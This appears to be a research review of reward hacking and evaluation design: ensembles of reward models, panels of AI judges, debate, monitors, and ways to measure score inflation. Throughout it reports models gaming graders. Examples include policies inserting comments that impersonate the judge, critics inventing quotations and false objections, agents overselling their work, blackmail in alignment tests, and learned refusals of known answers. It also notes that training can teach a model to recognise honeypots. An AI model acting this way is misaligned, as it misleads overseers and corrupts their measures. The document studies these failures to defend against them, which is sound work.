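One reader objected that the ideas are unlikely to succeed or fail independently. If instead there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work and otherwise none do, a model that passes at the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If one model fails and the next passes, the chance that the passing model is aligned is 10%. If two fail before one passes, it is about 1%. A developer who kept trying until a model passed and then forgot the failures would badly overestimate the chance that it was aligned.

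Another reader argued that training on the test can be the better choice because it may produce more aligned models, even though it may also make the test less informative. For example, if every model passed after training, training on the test would be better than holding it back if the share of aligned models rose from 10% to 60%, but worse if it rose only to 30%. The developer could not tell from the test which had happened, because every model would pass in both cases.

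Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* also argues that using a detector to develop repairs, or even training against it, has some value, and that detectors that are harder to fool probably offer more. The dispute is therefore partly about particular tests. A test that a model can pass only by behaving well is safe to train on, but it is difficult to establish that a test has this property before training on it.

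Keeping a test separate from training also takes care. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* concerns the model's written chain of thought, a measure that developers meant to protect. It warns that companies can accidentally put training pressure on such measures. For instance, training on examples that resemble honeypots may teach a model to recognise honeypots, and the developer would then see good results on tests never formally used in training.

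Researchers could test this directly by taking models with known faults and several ways of detecting them, then training against only one detector. After training, they would measure how often the faults still occur and how well the other detectors find the remaining cases. If those detectors also found a smaller share than before, the training would have hidden the faults even from detectors it didn't use.

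### Whether the habit of reward hacking spreads

The habits that fixes are meant to correct can also carry over between settings. Greenblatt thinks models oversell mainly because training rewards them for gaming tasks that are hard to grade, and that they keep doing so in ordinary use. This is his interpretation of what he has seen, and he has not tested it by changing the training.

Two of the experiments above bear on a more general version of the claim. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether rewards from other parts of training had caused the blackmail. Alignment improved during reinforcement learning even without their added documents, and they concluded that the safety training, almost all of which was chat without tools, had left a gap. In OpenAI's experiment, scores on every chat test except the one for blackmail also improved during reinforcement learning.

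So reinforcement learning does not always make a model's wider behaviour worse. But OpenAI trained on problems with checkable answers, whereas Greenblatt blames tasks without them. Neither experiment was designed to teach a model to exploit one grader and then measure its other behaviour, which would be the most direct test of whether the habit spreads.

Chen and colleagues' agents reduced reward hacking in a model with 2 billion parameters, both on questions that revealed how an answer would earn its reward and on a task where the model could tamper with its own marking. The model then also chose points over ethical conduct less often in text adventures. This is some evidence that the behaviours have something in common, at least in a model of that size, but removing a habit may work differently from acquiring one.

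More varied training can limit such failures. When Anthropic added descriptions of tools to its chat-based safety training, misbehaviour in the agentic tests fell substantially, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. In another approach, inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable there, in the hope that it will learn to do so only with permission. Greenblatt says that in practice neither inoculation prompting nor training a model's character has removed the problems he sees.

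He also expects inoculation prompting to work less well if companies start to train on real use, because the developer could add the permission only after the model had acted under the user's ordinary instructions. Repeating the task with the permission in place would avoid this, but that isn't always possible once an agent has sent an email or changed a live system.

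## Review designs meant to keep the score informative

A developer can change the review an agent is optimised against instead of repairing the agent. Each change researchers have tried removes some of a reviewer's errors but has drawbacks. If a change removes only the errors private to one reviewer, the remaining score inflation will still carry over to other reviewers.

### Combining reward models

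A group of reviewers, called an ensemble, should be harder to exploit than one reviewer if its members make different mistakes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same preference data, starting from the same pretrained model but with different random seeds. As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a large gold evaluator supplied the labels. In some runs, Coste and colleagues mislabelled 25% of the pairs to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

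The comparison covered three ways of combining the five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In this invented example, the penalty is half the variance of the scores.

| Report | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model overrates it | 9, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.8 | 5 | 4.5 |
| None overrates it | 5.5 from all five | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
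| All five overrate it | 9 from all five | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Averaging ranks the first report above the second, although only one reward model gives the first a high score. The two more cautious rules reverse that order. All three rules rank the last report highest because all five reward models make the same mistake.

When the reward models chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% with the noisy labels. With those labels, averaging the models' scores still led to over-optimisation, but the cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it with no noticeable loss of quality. Preventing it with a single reward model took a penalty 20 times as large, which made the final policy considerably worse.

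Random label noise and random seeds mostly produce errors private to each model, so these experiments may make ensembles look better than they are. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used preferences from human annotators and got less encouraging results. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five models that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

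Ensembles of reward models were also more effective when their members differed in pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues used the reward models to choose among summaries, then had a larger reward model compare each chosen summary with one from the starting model. The larger model rated the chosen summary higher 90% of the time when the ensemble's members differed in pretraining, 87.3% when they differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% when a single reward model made the choice.

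Some exploits persisted even with the more varied ensembles. About 8% of the answers that annotators preferred contained lists, compared with about half of the answers from an assistant trained against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for overall quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that once a policy has moved far from the training data, all the reward models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

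Varied pretraining takes a lot of compute. A single reward model with several output layers, each giving its own score, takes less. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a model with three such layers reached about the same gold score as an ensemble of three separate models. But the layers share the rest of the network, so they probably share many errors too.

### Panels of AI judges

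A panel of language models from different companies might seem more varied than five reward models trained on the same data. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the standard formula for how much averaging helps. If J judges have errors of equal variance, with an average correlation of ρ between them, then

effective number of judges = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models from seven families provided only about two independent votes' worth of information. In the formula, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4, at which even an unlimited number of judges would count as only 2.5 independent votes.

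Disagreement within a panel is a poor warning sign because it reflects only the errors that judges don't share. As in the two-reviewer model, the scores alone cannot reveal an error that every judge makes. Afrin and Shihab prove this for panels of any size, so detecting shared error requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

Requiring unanimous approval doesn't solve this problem. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* tested a panel that accepted an answer only if a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge all did. The panel's false-positive rate rose from 44% to 55% after the policy trained against its own Qwen judge, and training against the panel itself didn't help.

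Judges can also share unjustified doubts. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained policies with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering raised the expected score only if the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer. With a lenient judge, the policies learned to answer everything, so Yue and Vance made the judges stricter.

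The strict judges then rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. After training against one of them, a Llama policy refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it named 94% of the refused capitals correctly, so it hadn't forgotten them. A majority vote of five judges did little to prevent this, and policies still refused 85% and 95% of such capitals. When one of four judges from different developers rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three usually did too.

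Among the 750 training questions, the policy correctly answered only 12 about the capitals of former states. In one experiment, Yue and Vance changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. The Llama policy refused 5% of new questions of this kind when all 12 were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected. Judges' mistakes about single answers hardly spread. Each judge rewarded its own policy's wrong answers more often than other judges did, but only about 9% of that difference carried over to new questions.

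The loss did not show up in accuracy or in the overall refusal rate. Yue and Vance recommend counting a judge's rejections by question type before training and the policy's refusals by question type afterwards.

They also tried training without a judge. The untrained policy answered each question 32 times, and if at least 20 answers agreed, that answer was treated as correct. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. On new questions, policies trained this way did about as well on average as those trained with the real answer key, and they refused only 9% to 11% of the former-state capitals. The method worked less well where a policy was overconfident, and a developer needs some labelled questions to detect overconfidence. It is also hard to apply to research reports, which can't simply be counted as agreeing or disagreeing.

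### Retraining the reviewer

A developer can also collect the agent's latest outputs, label them, and retrain the reviewer on them. If the labels are right, this can remove reviewer errors that the agent has started to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes WebRL, a system that trains its reward model on the agent's current attempts. The survey still describes the reliability of AI judges under sustained optimisation as an open problem.

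Because the reviewer stays fixed between updates, the agent can find new errors in it to exploit. This may happen quickly, since the policy that Lyu and colleagues trained soon switched to another exploit after a rule blocked the first. More frequent updates give each new exploit less time to spread, but they require more labels.

If the housing association labelled new reports with its AI judge, the retrained reward model would learn the judge's errors. If the heating engineer labelled them instead, the labels would not contain the errors that only the judge makes, but she would no longer be a held-out reviewer.

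### Hiding or randomising the criteria

If an agent can't predict the review criteria, it can't tailor its work to them. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI benchmarks, using a model that hides which tasks will be tested. It cites a similar 2018 economic model of pay by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, in which an employer doesn't reveal how much each performance measure counts.

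In the model, an evaluator announces how it will draw the tasks, a developer chooses which AI model to submit, and the evaluator then draws the tasks and publishes a score. If the tasks are fixed and public, the developer has no reason to improve at anything else. If the evaluator draws one task at random, the developer does best by maximising the average score over all the tasks it thinks might come up. Random drawing can encourage skills that the evaluator cannot test, as long as the developer thinks they might be tested.

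The result therefore depends on the developer's beliefs. Suppose an agent divides ten hours between checking and polish, the review will cover only one of them, and the score is the square root of the hours spent on it. If the agent thinks the review is equally likely to cover either, it does best by spending five hours on each. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that the review will cover polish, it does best by spending 9.4 hours on polish and 0.6 on checking.

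Truong and colleagues prove that the loss in average performance, weighted by how much each task matters to society, is at most

4B × the distance between the developer's beliefs and the tasks' real importance

B is the largest possible difference between two AI models' scores on any task. The distance is the share of probability that would have to move to make the beliefs match the tasks' real importance. The loss cannot exceed B, so this guarantee is useful only if the distance is below 0.25. In the example, if checking and polish matter equally, the distance for the 80% belief is 0.3, so the guarantee no longer limits the loss.

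Repeated reviews also reveal what the evaluator tends to test. If the evaluator reveals k tasks in each round, out of N possible ones, the limit on the loss after t rounds is

4B × kt / (kt + N)

This version assumes that the developer knows about all the tasks and starts with accurate beliefs. The limit stops being useful once kt reaches a third of N. With ten tasks a round out of 1,000, this happens in the 34th round. A reinforcement-learning run with 256 reviews per step, each using ten randomly drawn criteria, would pass that point in its first step. However, an agent in training may see only its scores, not the criteria, in which case it would learn less from each review than the developer in the model.

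Revealing fewer tasks slows this learning but makes the scores noisier. The evaluator can also look for neglected tasks, for example through user complaints, and test them more often. In a simulation with 400 benchmark questions, the loss grew steadily over 200 rounds when the evaluator made no such corrections, but peaked and then fell when it did. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and rarely corrected the selection, as Truong and colleagues believe many benchmarks do.

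Random criteria don't help with an error that affects all of them. If the judge overrates confident writing whichever criterion it applies, confident writing will always raise the score. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, argues more broadly that whatever an AI reviewer of scientific papers rewards becomes a target, so no AI reviewer is immune to gaming. Hullman accepts automated checks for basic problems such as fake citations. For any measure used to judge scientific quality, Hullman wants developers to state what they assume it shows and how authors may respond. Secrecy would make such assumptions harder to challenge, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks can reduce public accountability.

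### Helping the judge

Some designs change how the judge reaches its verdict. In the self-play study, a judge rejected nearly all wrong answers once it had to write down its own answer first. When this judge supplied the training reward, its false-positive rate stayed at zero. If the judge works independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. The method also needs answers that can be matched exactly.

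Debate is meant for tasks the judge can't solve reliably. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems. The model wrote a solution and then, under different instructions, a critique of it. A weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If it voted "correct" six times, the solution earned 0.75 and the critique 0.25. The critic therefore gained by exposing mistakes that the judge might otherwise have missed.

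The debate training did not use the answer key, so the key could serve as the measure of true quality. Kenton and colleagues also trained one model against the judge without a critic and another directly against the answer key.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the accuracy gap between using the judge alone and using the answer key. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy with debate stayed close to its peak as training continued. With the judge alone, accuracy fell after the peak, and a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training. The policy trained with the judge alone had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its outputs contained them by 30% of the way through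 training.

The critic also learned to raise its score by writing much longer critiques, which swayed the judge. With no limit on length, it won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left little room to explain a subtle mistake. Critics told to confirm correct solutions still learned to attack them, because they scored higher when the judge rejected a solution. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, critics often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the model reply to the critique partly made up for the judge's weakness.

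Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections. Debate also takes more training steps and is harder to set up. A judge may find it much harder to tell whether a persuasive criticism is right for a research report than for a maths problem, which has a definite answer.

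A developer can also add a monitor that looks for reward hacking and penalises it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested this mainly with monitors that had no access to ground-truth labels, and measured hacking separately from the monitors' verdicts. On programming tasks, models still learned to hack in most runs with simple penalties. On medical questions and biographies, some better designs reduced hacking to its level before training.

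### Measuring what carries over

All these designs can leave errors that other reviewers share, so a developer still needs to measure how much of a gain is real. The housing association could do this in five steps.

1. Before optimising the agent, set aside one reviewer and a sample of tasks for which specialists will establish true quality. Don't use either to choose prompts, model versions or when to stop.
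2. Choose a held-out reviewer whose errors differ from those of the training reviewer.
3. After optimisation, have the training reviewer, the held-out reviewer and the specialists score reports from the old and new versions of the agent, without knowing which is which.
4. Divide each rise by the standard deviation of that reviewer's scores for ordinary reports, then compare it with the rise in true quality.
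5. Replace the held-out reviewer once its results have guided a choice.

For the second step, the association can subtract the specialists' scores from each reviewer's scores on a batch of ordinary reports. The differences estimate the reviewers' errors, and a low correlation between them is a good sign. But specialists make mistakes too, and using the same specialist's scores for both reviewers puts the same mistakes into both sets of differences, which makes the reviewers' errors look more alike than they are. Afrin and Shihab propose using two specialists with independent errors. The association would subtract one specialist's scores from the judge's and the other's from the engineer's, then calculate the covariance between the two sets of differences.

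Reviewers' errors may also become more alike during optimisation, so their backgrounds still matter. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for reward hacking with two evaluators, only one of which had learned from the same preference data as the training reward models. They found more hacking with the other evaluator. They also warn that Anthropic's test with split preference data may understate the problem, because both of its reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data.

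The fourth step puts scores on different scales into comparable units, but a simple comparison can hide inflation. In the two-reviewer model, the engineer's score for the winning report was 1.88 standard deviations above average, and its true quality was 1.77 above. The two look almost the same, even though the engineer overrated the report. The errors in the engineer's scores increase their standard deviation, which makes the rise look smaller. A better estimate, with every gain in standard deviations, is

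inflation = reviewer's gain − (correlation with quality × gain in quality)

In ordinary reports, the correlation for the engineer was 0.71. Without inflation, the engineer's score should have risen by 0.71 × 1.77, or about 1.25 standard deviations. The other 0.63 standard deviations are inflation.

The ground-truth sample can be fairly small if the gain is large. With 50 independent reports from each version of the agent, the estimated gain in quality has a standard error of about 0.2 standard deviations. A sample of that size is enough to detect a gain of 0.5 standard deviations, but not one of 0.1.

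The last step is necessary because choosing a version by its held-out score inflates that score. Suppose the engineer scores 25 reports from each of 20 equally good versions of the agent, and the association keeps the version with the highest average. Chance alone will make that average too high, on average by about 0.37 standard deviations of the individual report scores. As with the model variants on Chatbot Arena, a fresh test would remove this error but not the advantage of a style the engineer overrates.

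Scores in machine learning competitions can also rise by chance when entrants repeatedly submit models to the same hidden test data. Truong and colleagues cite work by Blum and Hardt that keeps leaderboards accurate with methods for reusing held-out data. Organisers can make such data last longer by revealing less about each result, for example only whether a new version beats the previous best by a clear margin. This protects against overfitting to particular test questions, but a developer can still gradually learn what kind of work the reviewer prefers.

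Afrin and Shihab's limits on score inflation hold for an agent that adapts to earlier scores only if the panel's errors on the agent's next attempt still average zero, whatever has happened so far. That assumption becomes doubtful once the agent has learned what the panel overrates.
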